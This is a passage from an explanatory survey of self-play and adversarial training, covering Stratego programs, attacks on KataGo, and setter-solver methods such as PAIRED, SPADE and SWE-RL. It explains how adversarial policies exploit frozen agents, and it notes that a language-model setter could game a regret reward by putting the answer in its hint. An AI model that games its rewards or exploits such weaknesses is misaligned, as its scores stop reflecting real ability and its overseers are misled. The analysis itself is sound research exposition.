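Another, simpler reason may be the amount of training data. In self-play the current policy occupies all four seats and learns from every decision, whereas against Smart it occupies only one. The same number of games therefore gives the self-play agent about four times as many decisions to learn from. Patwa's comparison does not separate this effect from that of the opponents, but training the script-only agent for four times as many games would help.

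The size of the effect is also uncertain. With 1,000 test games, the gap between 29.9% and 32.5% for Monte Carlo Q could easily be luck. The gap between 37.8% and 43.5% for PPO is too large to be explained by luck in the test games alone, but each setting had only one training run, and another might have turned out differently. In self-play, a small bonus for keeping the policy random raised PPO's result against Smart from 37.1% to 43.5%, about as much as the choice of opponent did.

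Other cases show that the result depends on the game and the training budget. In Littman's soccer game, the random opponent was so easy that Q-learners beat it equally often whether or not they had trained against it. In Core War, Kumar and colleagues showed that specialists focused on one fixed opponent were very good at beating it. Self-play is therefore not always the best way to beat a known script, but Patwa's results are a reason to try it when training time is short.

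### When a script is the better choice

Scripts are most clearly useful at the start of training, when a learned opponent may win every game and leave the agent with nothing to learn from. A designer can make a script as weak as necessary, such as the SMAX enemies that never shoot. The boxing robots of Yin and colleagues started against an opponent that stood still. The designer can then move on to stronger scripts or to self-play. In SMAX, though, the settings mostly change the enemy's style, and nobody has ranked the 63 scripts by difficulty, so a designer who wants to increase difficulty steadily would first have to measure each script's strength.

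A script also suits research on teamwork, as in the tag experiments of Peng and colleagues. If both sides learn, a team may win more often because it coordinates better or because its opponents have got worse. But the script has to make teamwork necessary. In some SMAC battles, the agents could win by repeating memorised moves, so a high win rate was weak evidence that they could react to one another. Designers can easily check for this before relying on a benchmark by training blind agents, as Ellis and colleagues did.

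As a fixed yardstick, a script lets researchers compare agents trained years apart. It works best if the agents have not trained against it, as the SMAC-HARD results show. It also works better for finding faults than for ruling them out. When a simple script beats a trained policy in an even game, the policy clearly has a weakness. When the policy wins, a cleverer opponent might still beat it. (The same caution applies to language models that developers train to resist a fixed set of attacks.)

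A pool can contain both scripted and learned opponents, like the one that Sánchez Roncero and colleagues used for their drones. *SLICR* (Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) similarly extended SMAC-HARD by using learning algorithms to create additional opponents.

Rafieioskouei and colleagues distinguish between two aims for a learner facing a mixed pool, which are to find one strategy that works against every opponent or to find a good response to each. In their example, a ship has to sail around an obstacle to reach a port while a pirate it cannot see may be waiting on either side. No fixed route is safe, but if the ship knew which side the pirate was on, it could take the other. Unlike the ship, a StarCraft team that faces a random script can watch how the enemy behaves and adapt during the battle. To do so, its policy needs some memory of what the enemy has done so far.

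## Stratego and Go: how exploitable self-play champions are

Programs trained by self-play have beaten the best human players at both Stratego and Go. In Stratego, hidden pieces make self-play prone to cycling through strategies, so researchers designed the training to prevent it. In Go, self-play reached superhuman strength without such measures, but an opponent trained only to beat one of the strongest programs won nearly every game against it.

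### DeepNash and its mirrored penalty

In Stratego, two players secretly arrange 40 pieces each and try to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. Each player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, compared with 1,326 possible starting hands in Texas hold'em poker. Opponents can infer a player's hidden pieces from predictable habits, so good play has to be partly random, as in matching pennies.

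Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe DeepNash, which DeepMind trained by self-play without any human games. Its learning method, regularised Nash dynamics, repeats three steps:

1. Penalise each player for straying from a reference policy.
2. Let both players learn until their policies settle.
3. Make these policies the new reference.

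The penalty is mirrored. Suppose the player to move picks action a with probability π(a), and the reference policy picks it with probability π_ref(a). The player's reward then changes by

−η log(π(a)/π_ref(a)),

where η sets the strength of the penalty, and the opponent's reward changes by the same amount in the other direction. With η = 0.2, a player who chooses a move with probability 0.8 where the reference has 0.4 pays the opponent about 0.14 points. A player earns a bonus for a move that it chooses less often than the reference does, but averaged over all its moves it never gains by straying.

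The game therefore stays zero-sum. In a game of many moves, mirroring also gives each player a reason to steer towards positions where the other's policy is far from its reference. But this incentive disappears as the reference approaches the policy, because a policy that equals its own reference incurs no penalty.

The penalty stops the circling but shifts the equilibrium, so the reference has to move. Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, using η = 0.2 and a poor initial reference that almost always shows heads. The percentages for round 1 come from their paper, and those for later rounds extend the calculation.

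| Policies | Matcher shows heads | Opponent shows heads | Average exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reference | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1.00 |
| After round 1 | 89.6% | 26.3% | 0.63 |
| After round 2 | 47% | 39% | 0.14 |
| After round 3 | 48% | 50% | 0.02 |

Within each round, a measure of the players' distance from that round's solution keeps falling, so their strategies cannot cycle. Across rounds, the solutions provably converge to an equilibrium of the original game. DeepNash only approximates this procedure, ending each round after a fixed number of learning steps and gradually blending the old reference into the new one. Its network also gives every legal move some probability, which led to occasional blunders, so Perolat and colleagues added steps to remove very unlikely moves.

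In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked Stratego games on the Gravon website and reached third place in its all-time ranking. Perolat and colleagues say it learned an approximate Nash equilibrium. But they also explain that estimating a best response during training is computationally intractable in Stratego, so they could not directly measure how close DeepNash was to equilibrium.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) points out that most strong players had left Gravon by the time DeepNash played there, and that its opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. DeepNash did less well at the 2023 Stratego World Championship, where it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

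### Regularisation without a moving reference

A simpler method from 2022, magnetic mirror descent, puts the penalty in the policy update and leaves the reward alone. At each update, the new policy maximises

expected value − α × (distance from a reference policy) − (1/η) × (distance from the previous policy).

Here η is the step size. The first penalty damps the circling, and the second keeps each step small. Rudolph and colleagues tested a version with a fixed reference policy that chooses all actions equally often. The first penalty then amounts to a bonus for acting randomly, and PPO's usual limits on policy changes replace the second. The result is close to an ordinary policy-gradient method.

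A fixed reference has a cost. As *NashDreamer* (2026) explains, with a constant penalty the players approach a quantal response equilibrium, in which they favour better actions but still sometimes choose worse ones. Some exploitability therefore remains however long they train. Designers can weaken the penalty over time, but *NashDreamer* reports no known proof that magnetic mirror descent then converges. (Proofs exist for some related methods in matrix games.)

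The simple methods did well in Rudolph and colleagues' exploitability tests. From these results, they hypothesised that well-tuned policy-gradient methods similar to magnetic mirror descent do at least as well as deep-learning methods based on fictitious play, growing pools of best responses (as in PSRO), or counterfactual regret minimisation, which several poker programs use. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, quotes this hypothesis. The tuning matters, since PPO did worse than magnetic mirror descent in earlier experiments.

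The approach also scales to games far too large for exact measurement. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network to play Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information, using plain policy-gradient self-play with rewards only for wins and losses. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the program beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

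### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues built their Stratego program, Ataraxos, on the same idea. They replaced DeepNash's mirrored penalty with one that weakens during training, and its changing reference policy with a fixed one that picks a movable piece at random and then moves it at random. The penalty's strength falls from 0.05 to about 0.002 over about 42,000 rounds of training.

The updates have to shrink along with the penalty. In the xy game, a weak penalty of strength τ stops the players from spiralling outwards only if the step size is below about 2τ, so halving the penalty halves the largest safe step. Ataraxos starts with a strong penalty and large updates, which give rapid early progress, and ends with a weak penalty and small updates. Its learning rate for moves falls to a twentieth of its initial value.

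When Sokota and colleagues reduced the penalty too slowly, the program stayed weak. Reducing it too fast led to quick improvement at first, but the program's choices then became too predictable. It had little capacity left to learn and was often easy to exploit.

The reward for the moves is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The penalty affects only the decision at hand, so a player doesn't plan ahead to avoid future penalties, and its opponent gains nothing from them. A separate network arranges the pieces before each game and gets a bonus for varied setups. This bonus isn't subtracted from the opponent's reward, but it gives the two sides no reason to cooperate because it depends only on the player's own choices, like the fuel penalty in the attacker-defender game.

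To check for cycling, Sokota and colleagues played 22 saved versions against one another, with at least 2,000 games per pair. Later versions generally beat earlier ones. This is much better evidence of progress than a reward curve, although it covers only opponents from the same training run.

Ataraxos plays with a moving average of its network parameters that gives most of the weight to recent ones. Averaging can fail badly when the networks differ a lot, but recent networks are still similar. Across three training runs, the averaged network played at least as well as the latest one, and its results varied less. Straka and colleagues also found their averaged network consistently stronger.

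Both teams saved computation by training only on the moves with the largest advantages. Ataraxos used at most a quarter of all moves, including ones that turned out worse than expected as well as better. This made each round of training about 2.5 times faster, and the program also learned more from each game.

DeepNash chose its moves directly from its network. Ataraxos adds a search before every move:

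1. A second network, trained on games from the finished self-play policy, guesses the opponent's hidden pieces and produces a sample of complete positions.
2. The program tries each legal move in these positions and plays on for a total of 40 moves, using its own policy for both sides. It runs about 1,000 such playouts.
3. It averages the predicted results for each legal move.
4. It shifts its policy towards the moves with better averages and draws its move from the new policy.

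The last step is one more damped update, with penalties for moving away from the original policy and from the random reference. If two moves start out equally likely and one has an average 0.02 higher, the update makes that move about 2.5 times as likely as the other.

Search raised Ataraxos's rating from 2,095 to 2,218, but search without the penalty for leaving the original policy lowered it to 1,733. Sokota and colleagues explain that, without the penalty, the search overfits to quirks of the program's own network, which plays the opponent in the playouts. It then finds moves that work well against Ataraxos but badly against anyone else.

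| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Part of the reward, mirrored for the opponent | Mostly part of the policy update, not mirrored |
| Reference policy | Replaced after each round | Fixed |
| Search before each move | No | Yes |
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months | 16 GPUs for a week, plus 4 for four days |
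| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |

Sokota and colleagues tested Ataraxos in 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses and earned $100 for each win. At the 2025 World Championship, Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that the results appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

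Niemeijer did better against a sister program for Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces per side. It beat him by only 26 games to 21, with 3 draws, when it played without search. It then used search in a second series and won by 31 to 14, with 5 draws, even though he had already had 50 games to learn how it played.

### Opponents trained to beat one frozen policy

A learning algorithm can try millions of ideas, far more than the few a human champion can try in 20 games. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave and colleagues used this advantage against the simulated wrestlers, runners and goalkeepers that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play. They froze one agent, the victim, and trained a new opponent from scratch to beat it.

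In You Shall Not Pass, the new blocker learned to lie on the ground in odd positions, and the runner failed to get past even though the blocker never touched it. The runner observes its opponent's pose, and self-play had never exposed it to poses like these. They apparently affected how the runner's network controlled its own movement, causing it to produce useless actions.

After retraining against the new blocker, the runner could beat it but could no longer beat the normal one. Training against both restored its performance against each, but a newly trained blocker then beat it in a different way.

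These agents may have been easy to beat because they were not very good, and because a two-legged runner falls over after a small mistake. Go is a harder test because the best programs are far stronger than any human, and an attacker cannot win by making an opponent fall over. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

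### How the attack on KataGo works

KataGo learned Go by self-play. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses both to look ahead. Users can set the amount of search per move, measured in visits to positions in the search tree.

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary in much the same way, but it always played against a frozen KataGo and trained only on its own moves. During search, it used KataGo's network instead of its own to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker therefore needs a copy of KataGo that can be queried on any position, but not access to the network's parameters.

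An adversary that starts from random play would lose every game against full-strength KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained the adversary against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, then moved to later versions and more search as the adversary improved. The adversary could also learn from lost games, because its network was trained to predict more than the result, including which player would control each point on the board at the end of the game.

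The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, then passing itself to end the game. Under the computer rules KataGo used, an area does not count as a player's territory while enemy stones remain in it, even if those stones are doomed. KataGo had not captured the adversary's doomed stones, so it lost on points. This adversary took 20.4 GPU days to train, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

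This win depends on a detail of scoring, so Wang and colleagues blocked it with a hand-written rule that keeps KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result. They then trained another adversary against the protected version, and it found a weakness in how KataGo plays. The adversary leads KataGo into forming a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the group when KataGo fails to save it in time.

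The table shows both adversaries' results. The last column converts each win rate w into an average score, 2w − 1, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1.

| Adversary | KataGo version | Visits per move | Adversary's wins | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-pass | Original | No search | 99.9% | 1.00 |
| Ring | With the passing rule | No search | 100% | 1.00 |
| Ring | With the passing rule | 4,096 | 95.7% | 0.91 |
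| Ring | Original | 10 million | 72% | 0.44 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. With more search, it lost less often but still lost, perhaps because the search relies on the same network that misevaluates the ring. The attacks used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute, or at most about 2,200 GPU days, though the early-pass attack needed far less than that limit.

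The adversaries play Go badly and lose to amateurs, which creates a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs and amateurs beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues see this cycle as evidence against the expectation, drawn from the spinning-top picture of Czarnecki and colleagues, that games between very strong players are mostly transitive. The adversary is not a strong player in the ordinary sense, so the cycle connects very different levels of skill. But in a payoff table of only these three players, all would belong to the same Nash cluster. A sample of ordinary policies would miss such a cycle because nobody playing normal Go would think of the adversary's strategy.

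### Defences and human opponents

Go programs trained separately by similar methods evidently share this weakness. The ring adversary also beat other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to beat them consistently by copying its strategy.

Wang and colleagues also tested KataGo versions that had trained against the attack, and found that the core weakness remained. As with the runner, training against a known adversary does not protect a policy from the next one. The passing rule did not stop the ring attack, but it completely removed the early-pass trick without making KataGo noticeably weaker. Against the original version, the version with the rule won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 with 2,048 visits per move.

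A July 2026 match shows how different exploiting KataGo is from beating it at normal Go. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game series by two games to one. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* presents him as the first human to defeat KataGo. However, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports that Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 18.5 points at the start of the deciding game. In that game he avoided fights, protected his territory and won by 11.5 points. Even with the handicap, most observers had expected him to lose the series.

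### Estimating exploitability in large games

KataGo's results show that a policy can beat every known opponent and still be highly exploitable. When an attacker and the policy swap sides after every game, the value of the game is zero, so any attacker's average score is a lower bound on the policy's exploitability. If the adversary's win rates hold when each side plays both colours equally often, KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.91 with 4,096 visits and at least 0.44 with 10 million. Without search, it was at or near the maximum of 1. A stronger attacker could raise the two lower bounds for KataGo with search, but more games could lower them only by correcting for chance.

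Ataraxos's wins against other opponents do not show how exploitable it is. Niemeijer averaged −0.7 against Ataraxos, but exploitability is never below zero, since an attacker could always break even by playing Ataraxos's own policy. His defeat shows that one of the best human players could not find a large weakness in 20 games. It does not rule out a trained adversary finding one, just as KataGo's record against humans did not. Regularisation and random play may make Ataraxos harder to trap than KataGo, but its results against people and older programs cannot show whether they do.

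An upper bound on exploitability would require checking every possible response, which is infeasible in Go, with its roughly 10¹⁷² positions. A lower bound depends on how hard researchers look for weaknesses. At about the same time as the KataGo attack, Timbers and colleagues trained an approximate best response to a copy of AlphaZero, an earlier self-play program. According to Wang and colleagues, this attacker won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search but 65% against a version with 800 visits. Search might have removed much of the weakness, or the attacker might not have found the best way to exploit it.

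An adversary can also win by becoming a better player than its victim. Its win rate is still a valid lower bound on the victim's exploitability, but it doesn't reveal a specific weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore report the adversary's training compute along with its win rate, and check whether the adversary loses to opponents that the victim can beat.

More recent work offers two ways to improve these estimates. Rudolph and colleagues released programs that compute exact exploitability in five games, which are large for such calculations. Researchers can train an attacker in one of them and compare its score with that of the true best response. If the attacker falls far short, its failure to beat a Go or Stratego program would be weak evidence that the program is hard to exploit. Sokota and colleagues released the code for Ataraxos, including a simulator that runs millions of moves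 per second, so others can train an adversary against Ataraxos without spending what DeepMind spent on DeepNash.

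## Task-setters and solvers: opponents that win by making tasks impossible

The adversary that beat KataGo still had to play legal Go, but some designers give one side far more power. A setter agent builds a level, writes a problem or applies a disturbance, and a solver agent has to cope with it. The designers hope the setter will supply harder tasks as the solver improves.

Under a mirrored reward, the setter earns the negative of the solver's score, so its best move is to set a task nobody can do, such as a maze with no route to the exit. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, but the solver gets the same score whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from.

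### Three ways to reward the setter

One alternative to the setter's mirrored reward is regret, the score of a reference agent stronger than the solver minus the solver's score on the same task. Another is a reward that peaks when the solver succeeds half the time, such as 1 − 2|s − ½|, where s is the solver's success rate.

| | Easy task | Hard but solvable task | Impossible task |
|---|---|---|---|
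| Solver's success rate | 95% | 20% | 0% |
| Reference agent's success rate | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Setter's mirrored reward | −0.95 | −0.20 | **0** |
| Setter's regret reward | 0.05 | **0.70** | 0 |
| Setter's reward peaking at 50% | 0.10 | **0.40** | 0 |

The mirrored reward selects the impossible task, while regret and the reward that peaks at 50% success both select the hard one. If the solver always fails the hard task, however, regret rises to 0.90 and the other reward falls to zero. Regret can therefore favour tasks the solver cannot yet do, which give it no signal because it never succeeds. The reward that peaks at 50% can favour tasks with nothing to learn. If the task is to guess a coin toss, this reward is at its maximum of 1, whereas regret is zero because the reference agent cannot do better either.

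### PAIRED

In asymmetric self-play, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in 2017, the setter does each task first to ensure that it is solvable. The setter looks for the simplest task that it can do and the solver cannot. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues point out in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) that this confines the setter to tasks within an existing environment. Their method, PAIRED, lets the setter build new environments.

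PAIRED trains three agents. The adversary designs levels, the protagonist is the solver that the designer wants to train, and the antagonist is a second solver allied with the adversary. After both solvers have played a level, the method computes

regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score.

The adversary and the antagonist try to increase this number, and the protagonist tries to reduce it. On an impossible level, both solvers score the same, so the adversary earns nothing. If quick solutions score more than slow ones, the adversary earns most from the easiest level that the protagonist fails, so it has to find harder levels as the protagonist improves.

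The two sides still have opposite rewards, but they now compete over regret instead of the protagonist's score. Dennis and colleagues treat the adversary and the antagonist as one player that picks a level and a policy together. This makes the game two-player and zero-sum, so the minimax theorem applies, and in equilibrium the protagonist has the lowest possible worst-case regret. Without the assumption that the adversary and antagonist choose jointly, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

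They also give an example of why worst-case regret is a better goal than worst-case score. Policy A scores 0 on each of two levels, while policy B scores 100 on the first and −1 on the second. B has the lower worst score, so a designer who cares only about worst-case score would choose A. But A's regret is 100 on the first level, and B's is never more than 1.

In the main experiment, the adversary placed the solver, a goal and up to 50 blocks on a 13-by-13 grid. Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with a purely adversarial setter, whose reward was the negative of the solver's score, and with random placement. They then tested the solvers on human-designed layouts, with ten trials for each of five training runs.

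| Setter in training | Success in the labyrinth | Success in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Purely adversarial | 10% | 0% |
| Random placement | 0% | 0% |

Only PAIRED kept producing levels with longer and longer routes to the goal. Its solvers failed most trials on the two hard layouts, but solvers trained with the other methods almost never succeeded on them.

Designers can also prevent impossible tasks by limiting the setter's strength. In a second experiment, the setter pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot, with a force limit that rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own strength over 300 rounds of training. Once the purely adversarial setter reached full strength, it drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's setter had the same strength but kept the task feasible.

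### Where regret falls short

PAIRED needs some solvable levels to start from. Dennis and colleagues also tried a version in which the adversary built mazes by going through the grid square by square and choosing what to put in each. The longest routes that the protagonist learned to solve averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the standard version. The researchers suggest that an untrained adversary building this way mostly produces impossible levels. Both solvers then score zero, so the adversary's reward doesn't show which levels are better.

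Regret is also a noisy reward for the solvers, because it depends partly on how well the other solver happened to play. Protagonists learned to solve more complex mazes when they and the antagonist earned their ordinary scores and only the adversary earned regret, an arrangement that is no longer zero-sum. (The solvers in the table above did train on regret.)

A further problem is regret that no amount of learning can remove. Suppose a prize lies behind one of two doors and the solver cannot see which. The best policy for each level goes straight to the right door and scores 1, but a solver that has to guess averages ½. A setter rewarded with the exact regret can therefore earn an average of ½ from this task forever. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang et al., 2026) cites three later studies that found such tasks can bring learning to a standstill.

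In games with an opponent, regret depends on both the opponent and the level. Samvelyan extended the idea to two-player zero-sum games with MAESTRO, which keeps a separate store of high-regret levels for each opponent in a pool. It trains the learner on pairs of levels and opponents, since the opponent and level that each have the highest average regret may not make the best pair. He tested it in laser tag and car racing.

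### SPADE: hints instead of a second solver

Language models can write tasks as programs, which gives a setter much more freedom than placing blocks. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), one language model plays both roles. As the setter, it writes a game or a tool-use task in Python, along with a hint. As the solver, it attempts the task with and without the hint. The basic reward for the setter is

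regret = average score with the hint − average score without it.

The solver with the hint serves as the antagonist does in PAIRED. If the task is impossible, the hint doesn't help, so the setter gets no reward. In one published example, the solver's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.65 with the hint, so the regret was 0.35.

The reward that Liu and colleagues used in training combines both alternatives from the first table:

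0.4 × (regret, with negative values set to zero and the rest scaled to at most 1) + 0.6 × (a term for difficulty).

The difficulty term is highest when the solver wins 40–60% of its attempts without the hint, and it falls steadily outside that range. The solver earns its ordinary score on the task, so the rewards are not mirrored. The setter could still earn the full difficulty term by setting a game of pure luck.

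The next table shows a 30-billion-parameter model's average scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, code and reasoning. Each figure comes from the checkpoint that did best on the same benchmarks, which makes all the trained versions look somewhat better than they are.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| SPADE with a "learning potential" reward for the setter | 55.9 |
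| Fixed tasks written in advance by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| SPADE without a memory of earlier tasks | 53.2 |
| SPADE without that memory and without training the setter | 40.5 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the setter learned, and their results differ by almost 13 points. The solver performed worse after training on the untrained setter's tasks than with no training.

The choice of reward mattered less. Learning potential measures how far the solver's score on a task is from its recent average on tasks of that kind. If that average is 50%, the task-setter gets the same reward for an impossible task as for a trivial one, and none for a task that the solver wins half the time. Training with this reward still produced about 70% of the full method's gain, even though it seems a poor target. The comparison doesn't show how much regret itself contributed, since the full method relied more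 on the difficulty term.

Liu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of their game, the solver is optimal on every valid task at any equilibrium in which neither side randomises. The proof assumes that a hint raises the solver's score exactly to the best score possible without it, and that the solver can learn to do as well unaided. It also treats the hints as fixed, although in practice the setter writes them. A setter could therefore maximise regret by asking for a random password and putting it in the hint, and the solver would learn nothing. The prompt forbids hints that reveal the exact answer, but the regret reward favours them. Hints can also make the solver do worse, which shows up as negative regret. With the two smaller models that Liu and colleagues trained, average regret was below zero for long stretches.

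Regret does not reward variety either. SPADE normally gives the setter a new document from a large text collection for each task. Without these documents, the setter wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row.

### Bugs that come with a known fix

In software, a setter can start from a working program and break it. Restoring the original code is then a known solution, so the task is solvable without any second agent to prove it. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained a single language model to insert bugs into real software and repair them. If s is the share of repair attempts that succeed, the setter earns

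- −1 if the bug fails a set of validity checks,
- −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1,
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise.

The checks require, among other things, that some tests pass before the change and fail after it. Restoring any one of the changed files must also make at least one failing test pass, so the setter can't add irrelevant edits to a bug. The solver's reward is 1 for a repair that passes all the tests and −1 for any other.

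With eight repair attempts, a bug that the solver fixes once earns the setter 0.775, but a bug that it never fixes earns −0.8. The best reward is therefore right next to a heavy penalty, and luck decides which one a hard bug gets. If the solver's true chance of success is p, the setter's average reward for a valid bug is

1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸.

The average reward for a bug is highest when the solver's true success rate, p, is about 26%. A bug with a true success rate of 5% gets an average reward of −0.28, because the solver fails all eight attempts two times in three.

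The model improved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of real software issues, and did better than a version trained on issues and tests from human developers. But when Wei and colleagues gave the setter 1 for any valid bug and −1 for an invalid one, regardless of difficulty, the results were almost the same. The researchers suggest that a single noisy success rate gives the setter too little information about what makes a bug hard, and that bugs of the wrong difficulty waste effort but do no harm. The setter's instructions made a clearer difference. When the prompt only asked for bugs, the setter made trivial one-line changes. It produced better training tasks when told to remove substantial pieces of code or undo past improvements.

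### Estimates from a few attempts

A solver that fails every attempt may be facing an impossible task or just a very hard one. Liang and colleagues examined 63 inserted bugs, with four repair attempts at each. The solver failed every attempt on 47 bugs, succeeded every time on 3 and had mixed results on 13. Their learning method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), uses no critic and compares each attempt with the average for the same task, so the solver could learn only from the 13 bugs with mixed results. A stronger model, the teacher, fixed 17 of the 47 at least once in four attempts, which shows that those 17 were not impossible.

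SWE-growth uses the teacher to tell the setter which of these bugs are worth making. The setter's reward is

QF − (1 − Q)c,

where Q is 1 for a valid bug and 0 for an invalid one, and F is 1 if the bug is useful for training and 0 if it is not. The penalty c is 1 for changes that stop the program from running or do catastrophic damage, 0.4 for other changes that break the rules, and 0 for a permitted change that causes no bug. A bug counts as useful in two cases. If the solver fails all four attempts and the teacher succeeds at least twice, the solver learns by imitating the teacher's repairs. If the solver sometimes succeeds but the teacher does so more often, the solver learns by reinforcement. The first case deals with the tasks beyond the solver's reach that make regret troublesome.

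After this training, the solver fixed 31.7% of the issues in SWE-bench Pro, up from 27.7%. A version that also learned from the teacher, but kept an earlier reward for the setter and did not select tasks by the gap, reached 29.9%. In another test, Liang and colleagues selected tasks by the gap between two frozen models instead of the gap between the teacher and the current solver. After one round, the solver reached 28.2%, compared with 30.2% for the standard method, which suggests that the gap has to be re-estimated as the solver changes.

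Four attempts give only a rough estimate, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a single attempt can change whether a task qualifies. Suppose the teacher and the solver each have a 50% chance of fixing a bug on each attempt. With four attempts each, the teacher will appear better 36% of the time. If the setter's reward were the measured gap, with negative gaps counted as zero, it would average 0.14 even though the true gap is zero. With 16 attempts each, as in SPADE, the average falls to 0.07.

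PAIRED estimates regret by taking the antagonist's best score over several attempts and subtracting the protagonist's average. Dennis and colleagues found that this reduced noise, but it overstates regret when luck matters. If both solvers win a game half the time by chance, the true regret is zero, but four attempts each give an average estimate of 0.44, and more attempts bring it closer to 0.5. A setter that maximises this estimate therefore has an incentive to look for games of chance.

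### Measuring progress without a reference agent

Sometimes there is no stronger agent, hint or known solution to compare with. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, where they trained two small networks from scratch. A generator writes short programs, and a learner tries to predict the bytes they output. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict, but rejected the idea because a program can emit random bytes, the equivalent of the impossible maze.

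They rewarded signs of learning instead. If L(y) is the learner's prediction error on output y, the generator earns

|⟨∇L(y), P ⊙ (θ_half − θ_now)⟩|.

Here θ_now is the learner's current parameters, and θ_half is its parameters halfway through training so far. The gradient ∇L(y) shows how training on y would change the learner, and P scales each parameter's change as the optimizer does. The reward is large when training on y would move the learner further in the direction it has been moving. Output the learner has already mastered produces almost no gradient, and random bytes push the parameters in directions unrelated to past progress, so both should receive little reward.

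Cowsik and colleagues tested the learner on natural data it had never trained on. The table gives the prediction error in bits per byte for networks with about a million parameters. Assigning equal probability to every byte would score 8.

| Generator's reward | Web text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with past learning | 5.34 | 5.96 |
| The same rewards, shuffled among programs | 5.96 | 7.14 |
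| Actual fall in the learner's error after an update | 7.40 | 7.59 |
| No generator, random programs | 7.75 | 7.83 |
| Alignment with the sign reversed | 10.62 | 10.59 |

Rewarding the generator directly for the fall in error worked badly, and some of those runs diverged. The shuffled rewards contained no information about which programs were useful, yet they preserved about three quarters of the gain over random programs on text and more than a third on images. Other parts of the method must therefore account for much of the improvement, possibly including the store of earlier programs that both networks keep training on.

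## Language models that play zero-sum games against themselves

A model that sets its own tasks may set impossible ones. Games with fixed rules avoid this problem, and since 2025 several groups have used them to train language models to reason. Developers usually train reasoning with reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, and someone has to collect both the problems and the answers. In tic-tac-toe or poker, a program can work out the winner from the rules. A model that plays against itself also has an unlimited supply of games and an opponent that improves as fast as it does. The researchers hope that the games teach habits, such as working through cases, that also help with mathematics.

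### One model in both seats

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation. In Kuhn poker, each player gets one card from a deck of three and can bet a single chip. In Simple Negotiation, players trade resources that they value differently. A trade can leave both players better off, but the reward is still zero-sum because only the player whose holdings gain more value wins.

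Training repeats these steps:

1. The program picks a game, and one model plays both seats. A prompt tells the model which seat it is in.
2. On each turn, the model writes out its reasoning and then its move.
3. At the end of the game, the winner receives 1 and the loser −1, or both receive 0 for a draw. There are no earlier rewards.
4. For each seat in each game, the program keeps a running average b of past results. After a result R, the new average is 0.95b + 0.05R.
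5. The advantage, A = R − b, applies to everything the model wrote in that seat, including the reasoning.

The running average serves as the baseline in place of a critic network. Training a four-billion-parameter model took about 25 hours on eight GPUs.

### Why each seat needs its own baseline

Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe wins 60% of games, loses 30% and draws the rest. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, the first player's average score is 0.3 and the second player's is −0.3. With each player's average as its own baseline, a win gives the first player an advantage of 0.7 and the second player, who had the harder task, an advantage of 1.3. A single average over both players would always be zero, like the output of the shared critic that Peterson and colleagues had to replace in their robot contests.

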